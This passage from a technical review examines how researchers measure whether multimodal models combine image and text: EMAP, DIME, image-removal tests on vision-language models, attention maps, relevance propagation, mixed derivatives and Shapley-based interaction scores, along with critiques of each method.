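| Instagram: semiotic relation | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: contextual relation | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: what the image adds | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which post is more popular | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, 603 posts | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
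| Twitter: sentiment, about 4,000 posts | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

On six of the seven tasks, removing the interactions barely lowered performance. In the last row, the interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points, and EMAP keeps all but 0.2 of those points, so the gain must come from better functions of the text alone and of the image alone. Many researchers would have taken that gain as evidence that image and text interact.

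The exception is the task of judging whether a tweet's image adds meaning and whether it shows what the text describes. On this task, EMAP lowered the score by 2.4 points and changed 14.5 per cent of the predicted labels. But retraining the same model from a different random start changed 24.5 per cent of the labels and barely changed the score. It is therefore risky to draw strong conclusions from the individual tweets whose labels EMAP changed.

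Hessel and Lee offer three possible explanations for the six near-ties. The tasks may not require much cross-modal reasoning, interactions may need more training data than these tasks provide, or the encoders may be too weak. For example, a network that can't recognise a flooded street can't learn that it clashes with a caption about a barbecue. The second explanation fits the Instagram tasks, with 1,300 posts, better than the Reddit task, which has 87,200 pairs and shows the same result.

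They also warn against concluding that additive models are enough in general. With one binary feature per modality, an additive score with a threshold reproduces 14 of the 16 possible logical functions, all except XOR and its opposite. But when they drew more than five million random logical circuits with three features per modality, additive models fitted none of them perfectly.

### Scores for pairs that never occur

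Nearly all the scores in EMAP's table are for mismatched pairs. With 500 posts, 249,500 of the 250,000 scores are for a text paired with another post's photo. A model usually hasn't been trained on such pairs, so its scores for them may be arbitrary, and these scores determine the row and column means. In visual question answering, many of the pairs make no sense. The average for "What is the woman doing?" includes scores for photos without a woman, a pairing that Goyal and colleagues had told their workers to reject.

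Suppose the caption and photo always agree in the real data, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. One model computes caption × photo, and another computes (caption + photo) / 2. Both output 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so their outputs match on every real post. The second model is additive and the first is not, but their outputs differ only on (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Mismatched pairs are needed to find out which function the network has learned, since the real pairs can't distinguish the two models. Knowing the function also matters if the model will later receive unusual posts. The objection is stronger when the goal is to explain how the model reaches its answers on ordinary posts, because EMAP may attribute an interaction to the model based on inputs it will never receive. A post's additive score also depends on which test set it is in.

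### Explaining one answer in two parts

EMAP summarises a model's behaviour over a dataset, though one can also check whether applying it changes a particular label. In *DIME*, Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022) used the same split to explain single predictions. They call the EMAP score of an input its unimodal contribution, and the remainder its multimodal interaction. They explain each with LIME, an earlier method that hides random parts of an input many times, records how the score changes and fits a linear model to the results. The weight of each image region or word in that model is its attribution.

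DIME runs LIME on one modality at a time, so a question about a photo gets four explanations, one for each modality's share in the unimodal contribution and one for each modality's share in the interaction. In one example, LXMERT is given a photo with a glass table, a bottle and a wine glass, and the question "What is the table made of?" It answers "glass". Ordinary LIME highlights the table and the bottle. In DIME, the photo's unimodal explanation covers the bottle, the wine glass and the table, all of which suggest "glass" even without the question, while its interaction explanation covers only the table.

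Lyu and colleagues compute the N by N table once and reuse it for every version of the photo with something hidden. Hiding part of one photo changes only that photo's scores, so each version takes N further runs instead of the N² needed to recompute the whole table. With 100 data points and 1,000 versions of the photo, this reduces the total from about ten million runs to about 110,000.

They checked the split between unimodal and interaction explanations on synthetic data with known correct explanations. Each input was a pair of ten-entry vectors, and the label depended on the sum of all entries plus the dot product. The first vector's unimodal explanation correlated at 0.98 with the vector itself, and its interaction explanation correlated at 0.96 with the products of matching entries. Plain LIME, which mixed the two, had correlations of 0.70 and 0.63.

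Their check on real models is weaker than it looks. They replaced the question about a photo with another one and compared the photo's explanations. The unimodal explanation barely changed, with a cosine distance of 0.001 for LXMERT, while the interaction explanation changed by 0.808. Only the second result is informative, because the unimodal explanation averages over all the questions in the sample and so, by construction, hardly depends on the one paired with the photo.

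Five people with some machine learning background then judged whether text, image, interaction or a mixture was decisive for each of 52 LXMERT answers. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 out of 5 with LIME to 3.77 with DIME, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.18 to 0.57. Everyone saw the LIME explanations first, so some of the gain may come from considering the same answers a second time. Agreement also doesn't establish that the judgements were right.

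Lyu and colleagues also sorted LXMERT's answers by whether the interaction explanation covered the right part of the photo. The explanation covered it fully in 69 cases. They give the total as 118, but the categories in their table add up to 138, so the share is between 50 and 58 per cent. In eight cases the model had picked out a wrong object that shared the relevant property, such as a white cat next to a dog with white paws. Elsewhere, the word "car" in a question was enough to produce the answer "street".

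Like EMAP, DIME relies on mismatched pairs. It also needs a continuous score for every possible answer, and it failed on a model that outputs only its chosen answer. A third modality would increase the table's size from N² to N³.

### Current models without their images

The same requirements make EMAP and DIME awkward to use with today's vision-language models, which write free text and take a lot of compute to run. Recent studies mostly go back to removing or swapping an input. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) randomly swapped images or questions in 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They preferred this to blank images because the model still receives a normal picture. Their main results come from a majority vote of three models with 8 to 34 billion parameters.

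With the right question and a wrong image, the models scored above the random baseline by 34.9 points on AI2D (science diagrams), 26 points on GQA and 11.4 points on MMMU (college-level problems). With the right image and a wrong question, they scored 41 points above the baseline on MMBench. The answer options stayed in place, so a model could choose the one that fit the image. Several benchmarks designed to prevent models from answering from the text alone let them answer from the image alone instead.

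Only four benchmarks (MME, POPE, V* and a set of questions about COCO photos) required both inputs, and models could still answer the COCO questions about relative location from the text alone. Larger models often relied more on single inputs, and Qwen3-VL, from late 2025, showed the same pattern as older models.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, leaving out the images without telling the models. The models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy. In a separate test with 200 questions about missing images, they confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time.

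The 70 to 80 per cent is easy to misread because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The table shows GPT-5.1 on three of the other benchmarks, calculated from the reported figures assuming that every question had its full set of four or five options.

| Benchmark | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Guessing (%) | Text's gain over guessing | Further gain from images |
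| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5 | 43.8 | 20 | 23.8 | 17.7 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5 | 43.9 | 20 | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 76.0 | 47.9 | 25 | 22.9 | 28.1 |

Asadi and colleagues report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. After subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, this no longer holds for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro. The text still contributes a surprising amount of accuracy, especially on the medical questions.

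Their proposed remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed 74 to 77 per cent of the questions in these three benchmarks. Three models guessing independently would remove about 49 per cent of questions with five options and 58 per cent of those with four, so chance could account for much of the deletion. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is worse than guessing. The filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so it gets them wrong again whenever the image doesn't change its answer. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores allow only relative comparisons, and that they do not claim models never use images.

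Other measurements from 2026 vary widely by task. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7 per cent on AI2D and 51.2 per cent on MMMU. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely changed the scores of Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash on three tasks but lowered them by up to 60 points on others. Gemma4-31B scored 100 per cent on one multiple-choice task without images because the layout of the options was fixed. The text can also reveal which questions are unanswerable in benchmarks meant to test whether a model notices them. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that, in one such benchmark, a simple classifier perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable questions using a model's internal representation of the question text.

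### Does a right answer without the image mean neglect?

A model that can answer from the text may still use the image when it has one. If a question and a photo both point to "tennis", the answer is the same with and without the photo, whichever of the two the model relied on. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image. It treats this comparison as a proxy because the output alone can't show whether an answer depended on the image.

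Removing the image may also disturb the model. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) gave the same text questions, without images, to the vision-language model LLaVA and to Vicuna, the language model it is built on. LLaVA did consistently worse, so its score without an image understates how much can be answered from the text. That score can also depend on the instructions. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks they compared when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess.

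Adding an image can lower a model's score. *PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish a caption that deliberately clashes with its image, as in sarcasm, from one that doesn't belong with it. Three of the four models scored higher without the image, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 38.3 to 55.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25. *PragMatch* takes this as a sign that the predictions depend more on textual cues than on the image. But a model that ignored the image would score the same with or without it, so the 17-point change means that the image does affect Qwen's answers, in this case by misleading the model.

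Giving a model conflicting inputs is a more direct test, because its answer shows which input it followed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews such experiments and reports that ten vision-language models followed the text when it disagreed with the image. Models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions rely too heavily on the image instead. In one study, changing the camera position cut their success rate from 95 to below 30 per cent, while changing the instruction had far less effect. The review attributes this to training data in which the image already predicts the instruction. If every training scene with a cup on the table comes with "pick up the cup", a robot can learn to pick up cups without using the instruction.

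## Attention maps and gradients in cross-modal transformers, 2019 to 2026

Removing or swapping an input can show that a model combines its modalities, but not which word it links to which part of the image. The transformers that researchers built for visual question answering from 2019 seemed to show these links without extra analysis, because they compute an attention weight for every pair of word and image part. Much of the later work examines how far to trust those weights.

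### Where the maps come from

LXMERT (2019) takes in a photo as a list of regions. A separate object detector, Faster R-CNN, picks out rectangles that probably contain objects, typically 36, and supplies a feature vector for each. The words and regions first go through separate transformer layers, then through cross-attention layers, where each word receives a weighted mix of the region vectors and each region a weighted mix of the word vectors. Researchers call this a two-stream design. Single-stream models such as UNITER and VisualBERT use early fusion instead, with words and regions in one sequence. ViLT (2021) is also single-stream but uses plain square image patches instead of a detector.

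Each layer contains several attention heads, which work side by side with different learned weights. For token i, a head computes

a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)
o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The query q, key k and value v are learned projections of the tokens' vectors, and d is the dimension of the queries and keys. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. In cross-attention, the query comes from one modality and the keys and values from the other.

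For the word "weather" in the caption of the flooded street, a cross-attention head gives each of the photo's 36 regions a weight, and a heatmap over the photo can show these weights. A weight of 0.6 on the flood water might suggest that the model has learned to connect the word with the water. *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (2022), a survey, describes earlier work in these terms and treats the largest weights between words and regions as proof that a model can link words to what they refer to.

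### Probing 144 attention heads

*Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) systematically examined attention maps in UNITER and LXMERT. UNITER's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so every input produces 144 maps. Most of the paper's tests of cross-modal links used Flickr30k Entities, a collection of captioned photos in which people marked the region that each noun phrase refers to.

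Cao and colleagues compared UNITER's reliance on text and images by adding up the attention weights that its summary token places on words and on image regions. Models like UNITER add this token to the input sequence, and its final vector usually feeds the classifier. Words received more weight on average, especially in the middle layers, and the researchers concluded that the model relies more on text for its decisions.

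They also looked for heads in which image regions attend to text, counting a head for a given input if at least one region put more than half of its attention weight on words. Only 15 per cent of UNITER's heads met this condition in more than half of the inputs, although one met it in 92 per cent. The single-stream design doesn't force heads to specialise like this, so the pattern must come from training.

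The table compares the average attention weight in UNITER between an image region and the phrase that refers to it with the average for random pairings. Each figure is for whichever head had the highest average.

| Type of object | Region draws on its phrase | Region draws on a random phrase | Phrase draws on its region | Phrase draws on a random region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
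| Animals | 0.285 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.047 |
| Instruments | 0.244 | 0.091 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| Clothing | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Matching phrases and image regions mostly get more attention weight than random pairs, so some heads do respond to the match. But a region showing a person puts nearly two-thirds as much weight on a random phrase as on the correct one, and clothing phrases put no more weight on their own region than on a random one.

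A stricter test is whether the weights alone are enough to recognise a matching pair. Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the weights from all 144 heads to decide whether a phrase and a region match. It was right 52.0 per cent of the time for UNITER and 53.7 per cent for LXMERT, where guessing gives 50. With the tokens' own vectors instead of attention weights, the best result was 59.1 per cent. I find this hard to reconcile with the idea that the maps display cross-modal links directly. The averages in the table differ, but the weights of individual matching and non-matching pairs evidently overlap so much that a linear classifier can barely separate them.

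The classifier did much better at naming the type of a link, such as "animals", scoring 75.1 per cent for UNITER. This is a weaker test because the words of a phrase can reveal the type by themselves. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this for the version based on token vectors, which exceeded 90 per cent. They also calculated their guessing baseline of 12.5 per cent as if all eight types were equally likely.

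"Behind the Scene" (Cao et al., 2020) also measured fusion without attention weights, by sorting each layer's token vectors into two clusters and checking how well these matched the split between words and image regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, UNITER's score fell from 0.36 in its first layer to 0.20 in its last, which the paper interprets as deeper fusion. LXMERT's score rose from 0.42 to 0.75 over four cross-modal layers, then dropped to 0.43 in the fifth. A rise doesn't necessarily mean less exchange between modalities, because a word's vector can absorb details from the image and remain very different from a region's vector.

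### Removing one modality to predict the other

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, used cross-modal input ablation instead of attention weights. Their method reuses two pretraining tasks: predicting a hidden word from the photo and the rest of the caption, and predicting the object class of a hidden region from the caption and the rest of the photo. They hid the target in one modality, removed information from the other and measured how much worse the prediction got.

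In one test, researchers take a captioned photo of a girl playing tennis, hide the word "girl", and compare three conditions: the full photo, the photo without the regions that show her, and no visual information. In the other direction, they hide her region and remove either the phrase about her or the whole caption. They replace removed regions with the dataset's average feature vector, which is uninformative but still resembles a normal input, and removed words with the placeholder used in pretraining.

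Overlapping regions complicate this, because removing the girl's rectangle leaves others that contain her. The usual overlap measure divides the shared area of two rectangles by their combined area, so it stays small when a large rectangle contains a small one. Frank and colleagues instead divided the shared area by the target's area and removed rectangles that covered at least half of the target.

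The researchers tested five models (LXMERT, ViLBERT, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER) on 14,433 pairs of phrases and objects. All five started from BERT, a text-only transformer, and had the same training data. The results are averages over ten random starts. Removing the photo worsened the prediction of words by up to 25 per cent. Removing the caption worsened the prediction of regions by only 1 to 10 per cent, and removing just the matching phrase worsened it by 0.5 to 3 per cent. These percentages refer to two different error measures, so their ratio means little. But the effects on regions were just as small, at 4 and 1 per cent, when the researchers trained a UNITER model to predict regions with cross-entropy, the kind of measure they used for words.

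These models use the photo to predict text much more than the reverse. Cao and colleagues had instead suggested that text takes in little visual information, because phrases put so little attention weight on their image regions.

Both teams studied UNITER and LXMERT on the same photos, although with differently trained versions. Their results are compatible if words collect small amounts of visual information from many regions. Thirty regions with a weight of 0.02 each would supply 60 per cent of the mix, but none would stand out on an attention map. Frank and colleagues' results support this, because removing the matching object hurt word prediction much less than removing the whole photo. However, part of that gap arose because some regions overlapping the object remained, and the gap shrank when they removed more of these regions.

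Frank and colleagues also looked for the cause of the asymmetry. Changing the training loss, the starting weights, the order of training or the amount of masking made no real difference. The object labels in the training data were a more likely cause, because they came from the detector rather than from people. In 10,159 cases where the caption's noun was one of the detector's classes, the detector's top choice matched it only 38 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the models learned to ignore the text because it didn't help to predict such noisy labels. This is plausible, but they did not train a model on clean labels to check.

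The 25 per cent probably overstates how much the photo contributes, because removing an input can also disrupt a model, as it did with LLaVA. A text-only BERT trained on the same captions did worse than the multimodal models did with the photo, but better than they did without it.

### Weight is not influence

The general objection to attention maps is that a weight measures a token's share in the mix, not its effect on the output. Frank and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019) on the difficulty of interpreting attention. Suppose two regions have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their value vectors would change the answer's score by 0.1 and 2 per unit of weight, respectively. Their contributions are then 0.08 and 0.40, so the second region contributes five times as much as the first, although the heatmap shows it with a quarter of the weight.

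An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no region is relevant. This may partly explain what Song, Li and colleagues observed in LLaVA-1.5 in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026). For the question "What type of plane is this?", the answer depended on a logo on the aircraft, but the tail received high attention in every layer. They marked relevant and distracting regions by hand in 1,000 examples. Attention to the relevant regions rose gradually over the model's 32 layers, while attention to the distracting ones stayed high throughout. They chose the distracting regions for their high attention, so only its persistence across layers is informative. They reduce this noise by subtracting an earlier layer's map from the last layer's, but the result is still a map of attention weights.

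Defenders of attention maps can argue that weights are a reasonable starting point and that gradients or interventions can correct them. In the calculation above, the gradients of the score with respect to the two weights are 0.1 and 2, and multiplying each weight by its gradient gives exactly 0.08 and 0.40. An intervention changes the weights and runs the model again. Attention knockout, for example, blocks chosen links between tokens. Gradients take less compute, but they describe only the effect of small changes. If the model gives an answer with a probability of 0.999, the gradient of that probability can be close to zero for every region, even though removing all the regions would change the answer.

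### Following relevance through the layers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined the gradient correction with a way of tracking relevance through a whole model. For a two-stream model such as LXMERT, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model and choose the answer to explain.
2. In every attention layer, multiply each weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to it, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. This gives a table Ā for each layer.
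3. Set up four relevance tables: R^tt (words to words), R^ii (image to image), R^ti (how much each image token matters to each word) and R^it (the reverse). Each token starts out relevant only to itself, so R^tt and R^ii have 1s on the diagonal, and everything else is zero.
4. Go through the layers from first to last. After a self-attention layer for words, add Ā R^tt to R^tt and Ā R^ti to R^ti. Do the same for the image side.
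5. After a layer in which words draw on the image, add (R̄^tt)ᵀ Ā R̄^ii to R^ti and Ā R^it to R^tt. The bars on R mark rescaled tables, in which a token's own share and the total it has absorbed from others count equally. The image side again follows the same rules.
6. Read off the summary token's row. In R^tt it gives the relevance of each word, and in R^ti that of each image region.

A single-stream model needs only one table R and one rule, which adds Ā R to R. Suppose the model has three tokens, which are the summary token, the word "weather" and a patch of flood water. In the first layer, the word draws on the patch with a corrected weight of 0.5, so the patch's relevance to the word becomes 0.5. In the second layer, the summary token draws on the word with a weight of 0.4. The rule then gives the word a relevance of 0.4 to the summary token and the patch a relevance of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.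 The last layer's attention map would give the patch zero weight, because the summary token never drew on it directly. The same problem affects Cao and colleagues' measure of modality importance, which counts everything that reaches the summary token through words as the text's contribution, including what the words took from the photo.

The update rules are partly heuristic. Tracing paths from the summary token back to the image would require only Ā R̄^ii in step 5. The extra factor (R̄^tt)ᵀ has no counterpart in the self-attention rule. Chefer and colleagues justify it by the mixing of words in earlier layers and report that ablations support it. Setting negative products to zero also removes all evidence against an answer. A large entry in R^ti doesn't establish an interaction, because an additive model can also pass image information to the summary token through attention.

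They tested the maps by removing tokens from 10,000 examples of visual question answering. If a map is accurate, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first, and barely change when the least relevant are removed first. LXMERT's accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80 per cent of the image tokens, starting with the least relevant. The method clearly beat raw attention and the other alternatives on image tokens, and did about as well on words as an earlier method by the same team. Accuracy never reached zero, since the model could still guess from the other modality.

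The team also applied the method to DETR, an object detector, and used the maps as outlines of the detected objects. Average precision was 13.1, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for attention rollout, which multiplies attention maps across layers without gradients. The tests are good evidence that the method ranks input parts better than raw attention does. But because they remove tokens from one modality at a time, they don't show whether it finds the right pairs of words and regions.

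### MultiViz and the mixed derivative

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, separated these questions into four stages, each with its own display:

1. *Unimodal importance* highlights the parts of each modality that matter, using existing methods such as LIME.
2. *Cross-modal interactions* highlights the parts of one modality that the model relates to a chosen part of the other.
3. *Multimodal representations* looks at single features in the network's last layer before the output. It highlights what activates a feature in the current input, and shows other inputs from the dataset that activate it most.
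4. *Multimodal prediction* approximates the step from these features to the answer by a weighted sum of a few of them, and displays the weights.

For the second stage, users can choose EMAP, DIME or a new measure based on derivatives. If a score is additive, f(c, p) = g(c) + h(p), its derivative with respect to c is g′(c), which doesn't depend on p, so differentiating again with respect to p gives zero. For the XOR formula c + p − 2cp, the result is −2. A nonzero mixed second derivative therefore proves that a model is not additive.

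To apply this to a word such as "birds", Liang and colleagues differentiate the score with respect to each entry of the word's vector, add up the results and differentiate the sum with respect to each pixel. The result highlights the birds in their example photo. The method takes two to three seconds per word, while DIME may need up to 10,000 runs of the model.

Adding up the gradient's entries can hide an interaction between a word and a photo. If the score is p(e₁ − e₂), where p is computed from the photo and e₁ and e₂ are two entries of the word's vector, the derivatives with respect to e₁ and e₂ are p and −p. Their sum is zero for every photo, even though the word and the photo interact.

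### When zero does not mean additive

Liang and colleagues call second derivatives "necessary and sufficient" for detecting interactions. This holds for smooth functions if one checks all inputs, but many networks consist of ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. The following network has two of them:

f(c, p) = ReLU(c + p) − 2 ReLU(c + p − 1)

For the four pairs of 0s and 1s, the network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. Its output equals c + p when c + p is between 0 and 1, and 2 − c − p when c + p is above 1. Each piece is additive, so its mixed derivative is zero. The derivative doesn't exist where the pieces meet, but standard software returns zero there too. The measure therefore detects no interaction, even though the network computes pure interaction, because all of the interaction lies in the switch between the pieces.

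Even with smooth encoders, the score's mixed derivative with respect to the two modalities is zero almost everywhere if the layers after fusion contain only ReLU units and weighted sums. The score is then locally a weighted sum of the two encodings. Cross-modal transformers are less affected because attention multiplies weights by values, and each can depend on both modalities.

The problem may have affected one of the eight models in *MultiViz*, a late-fusion network that predicts patient outcomes from hospital records. Liang and colleagues skipped its interaction stage and called the interactions negligible because all second derivatives were zero. If the layers that combine the modalities use ReLU units, those derivatives would be zero however strong the interactions were. Even in a smooth model, a zero at one data point doesn't rule out an interaction. For example, the function c²p² is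 not additive, but its mixed derivative, 4cp, is zero whenever c or p is zero.

A difference between actual inputs avoids the difficulty with ReLU units:

f(c, p) − f(c′, p) − f(c, p′) + f(c′, p′)

This quantity is zero for every additive model. For the XOR network, with c = p = 1 and c′ = p′ = 0, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The result depends on the replacements c′ and p′, which someone has to choose.

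### Can people predict the model's answer?

Liang and colleagues tested whether the displays help by asking people to use them to predict a model's output. Each setting had three users and 20 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Stages shown | Questions about photos (LXMERT) | Film genres (tensor fusion) | Sentiment in videos (MulT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | 55.0 | 50.0 | 71.7 |
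| + interactions | 65.0 | 53.7 | 76.7 |
| + what activates each feature | 61.7 | 56.7 | 78.3 |
| + similar examples | 71.7 | 61.7 | 100.0 |
| + prediction weights (all stages) | 81.7 | 65.0 | 100.0 |

The overall rise is encouraging, and agreement between users on the photo questions also rose, from 0.39 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. But the differences between settings are small. If every user judged all 20 examples, the increase from 55 to 65 per cent is only six more correct predictions out of 60. The paper reports 21 participants in the text and 15 in the table because the text includes two further settings with three users each. A larger run with 100 photo questions and all stages gave 80 per cent, so at least the final figure looks stable.

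The interaction stage used DIME for the photo questions, so the increase from 55 to 65 per cent is also not evidence for the mixed derivative. In the other two tasks, the interaction stage used the derivative and added 3.7 and 5.0 points.

In one of the two further settings, users saw only the similar examples and the prediction weights, and they still reached 71.7 per cent on the photo questions. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the examples rather than importance or interactions. If similar examples tend to have the same answer, a user can guess the answer without understanding how the model combined its inputs. In the sentiment task, adding similar examples raised the score from 78.3 to 100 per cent.

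In other studies with *MultiViz*, users had to name the concept behind a feature or say at which stage the model had gone wrong. These tasks had no answer key, so the researchers measured how much users agreed with each other. Agreement on concepts rose from 0.18 with highlights alone to 0.69 with similar examples and their highlights. Agreement on where the model went wrong on the photo questions rose from 0.14 with no displays to 0.60 with all of them.

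The most convincing result is a case study, because it led to a finding others could check. Three people inspected the five features most active when LXMERT gave wrong answers, and found that two of these features related to questions about colour. Among questions where the right answer or the model's answer was "blue", the model was correct only 5.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched the code and found that a widely used version of the image encoder swapped the red and blue channels. The feature displays located this fault, while the interactions had looked fine.

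### How researchers evaluate explanations now

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 publications from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining attention-based models. Most concerned either language alone or vision and language, and attention-based techniques were the most common way to explain a model. The review describes evaluation in the field as "largely non-systematic", with little consistency or robustness and little regard for how people interpret different modalities. It also notes that skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each layer, account for a large share of the information flow but have received little study.

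Kibria and colleagues found attention-based techniques to be popular partly because of how they selected studies. Their search required the word "transformer", and they excluded studies that validated a model by ablation without an established explanation method. Studies that only remove inputs and measure the effect may therefore be more common than they appear in the review.

Even explicit checks of an explanation method can be lenient. Liang and colleagues report that *MultiViz* passes two sanity checks because its displays differ between examples and between two models. An inaccurate method could easily pass both, since raw attention maps also change with the input and the model.

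## Scoring interactions with Shapley values, 2021 to 2026

The four-term difference that revealed the interaction in the XOR network shows that a model is not additive, but it does not show how much the interaction matters. A value of 0.25 could be large or small, depending on the scale of the model's output. One remedy is to convert the difference into a percentage using cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here, the players are the modalities and the payoff is the model's output.

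The Perceptual Score (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) and MM-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) measure only how much each modality matters. MM-SHAP does this whether or not the model's answer is right. SHAPE (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) also measures how much interactions between modalities improve performance. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) introduced InterSHAP, which measures the share of the model's output that comes from these interactions and needs no correct labels.

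### Dividing the credit for one prediction

Let v(c, p) be the model's output when both the caption and the photo are present, v(c) and v(p) the outputs when only one is, and v(∅) the output when neither is. A modality's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the modalities could be added. With two modalities, the caption comes either first or second:

φ_c = ½ [v(c) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(c, p) − v(p)]

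For example, a model might compute the AND of two binary inputs, a photo and a caption, which both equal 1. If we replace an absent input by averaging the output over its two possible values, the output is 1 with both inputs, 0.5 with one and 0.25 with neither. The caption adds 0.25 to the output if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. The photo has the same Shapley value, and adding both values to the starting 0.25 gives the full output of 1.

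An additive model that starts at 0.25 and adds 0.375 for each modality would have the same Shapley values. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two modalities, so they can't show whether the model has an interaction at all.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, measures the interaction separately. For two modalities it rests on the same four-term difference, now written with present and absent inputs:

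Δ = v(c, p) − v(c) − v(p) + v(∅)

With more modalities, it averages such differences over the possible sets of other modalities present. InterSHAP subtracts the caption's half of Δ from its Shapley value, which leaves v(c) − v(∅), and does the same for the photo. The interaction's share of the total effect is then

share = |Δ| / (|v(c) − v(∅)| + |v(p) − v(∅)| + |Δ|)

For AND, all three terms are 0.25, so the share is 33 per cent.

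If the replacements for absent inputs come from the same data that EMAP uses, v(c) and v(p) are EMAP's row and column means, and v(∅) is its grand mean. Δ is then exactly the part of the score that EMAP removes.

### The same model with a different baseline

The 33 per cent depends on what replaces an absent input. The table compares the average with another common choice, zero.

| Baseline | Both present | Caption only | Photo only | Neither | Δ | Share |
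| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Both rows use the same model and input, and both results are correct. They differ because the first compares this post with a typical post, while the second compares it with a post where both inputs are 0. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline.

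The effect also occurs in trained networks. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) studied networks that predict how long patients with brain tumours survive. For one network, the interaction share was 3.03 per cent when they replaced an absent modality with its average encoding, 3.51 per cent when they used another patient's encoding, and 12.13 per cent when they used zeros. They attribute the last figure to inputs unlike any in the data, and warn that high interaction scores in other work may have the same cause.

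Replacing an encoding with zeros works especially badly in networks that multiply features. If either encoding is zero, every product is zero, so the other modality alone can't change the output and everything is counted as interaction. Using values from other examples instead avoids this but creates mismatched pairs, which have the same drawbacks as in EMAP.

### Interactions that come from the output scale

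Most classifiers end by converting scores into probabilities, and this step alone creates interactions. Suppose a caption and a photo each add 2 to a score that starts at 0. The score is 0 with neither, 2 with either one and 4 with both, so the interaction is zero. A sigmoid turns these scores into probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Then Δ = 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, and the interaction share is 27 per cent. The second modality adds less than the first because the probability can't rise above 1.

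For rare classes the effect is larger and has the opposite sign. If the score starts at −5 and each modality adds 2.5, the probability is 0.007 with neither modality, 0.076 with one and 0.5 with both. Interaction makes up 72 per cent of the total increase in probability, even though the modalities' contributions to the underlying score simply add.

This casts doubt on one finding from InterSHAP, which uses class probabilities. Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network to identify four types of blood-forming cells from RNA and protein measurements. Over the whole dataset, the interaction share was only 1.9 per cent. For B-cell progenitors, which made up 1.4 per cent of the cells, the probability rose from a baseline of 0.007 to 0.529, and interaction contributed 0.45 of that rise. They concluded that predictions for the smaller classes depend largely on cross-modal interactions. But an additive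 score passed through a sigmoid would produce much the same pattern. And for monocyte progenitors, the other small class, RNA alone contributed 0.60 and interaction only 0.12.

One argument for the probability scale is that users act on probabilities. The interaction is real on that scale, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned to relate the two modalities. Swift and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the logarithm of the predicted risk. Their survival model computes the risk as the exponential of the network's output, which turns sums into products.

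### Tests with planted answers

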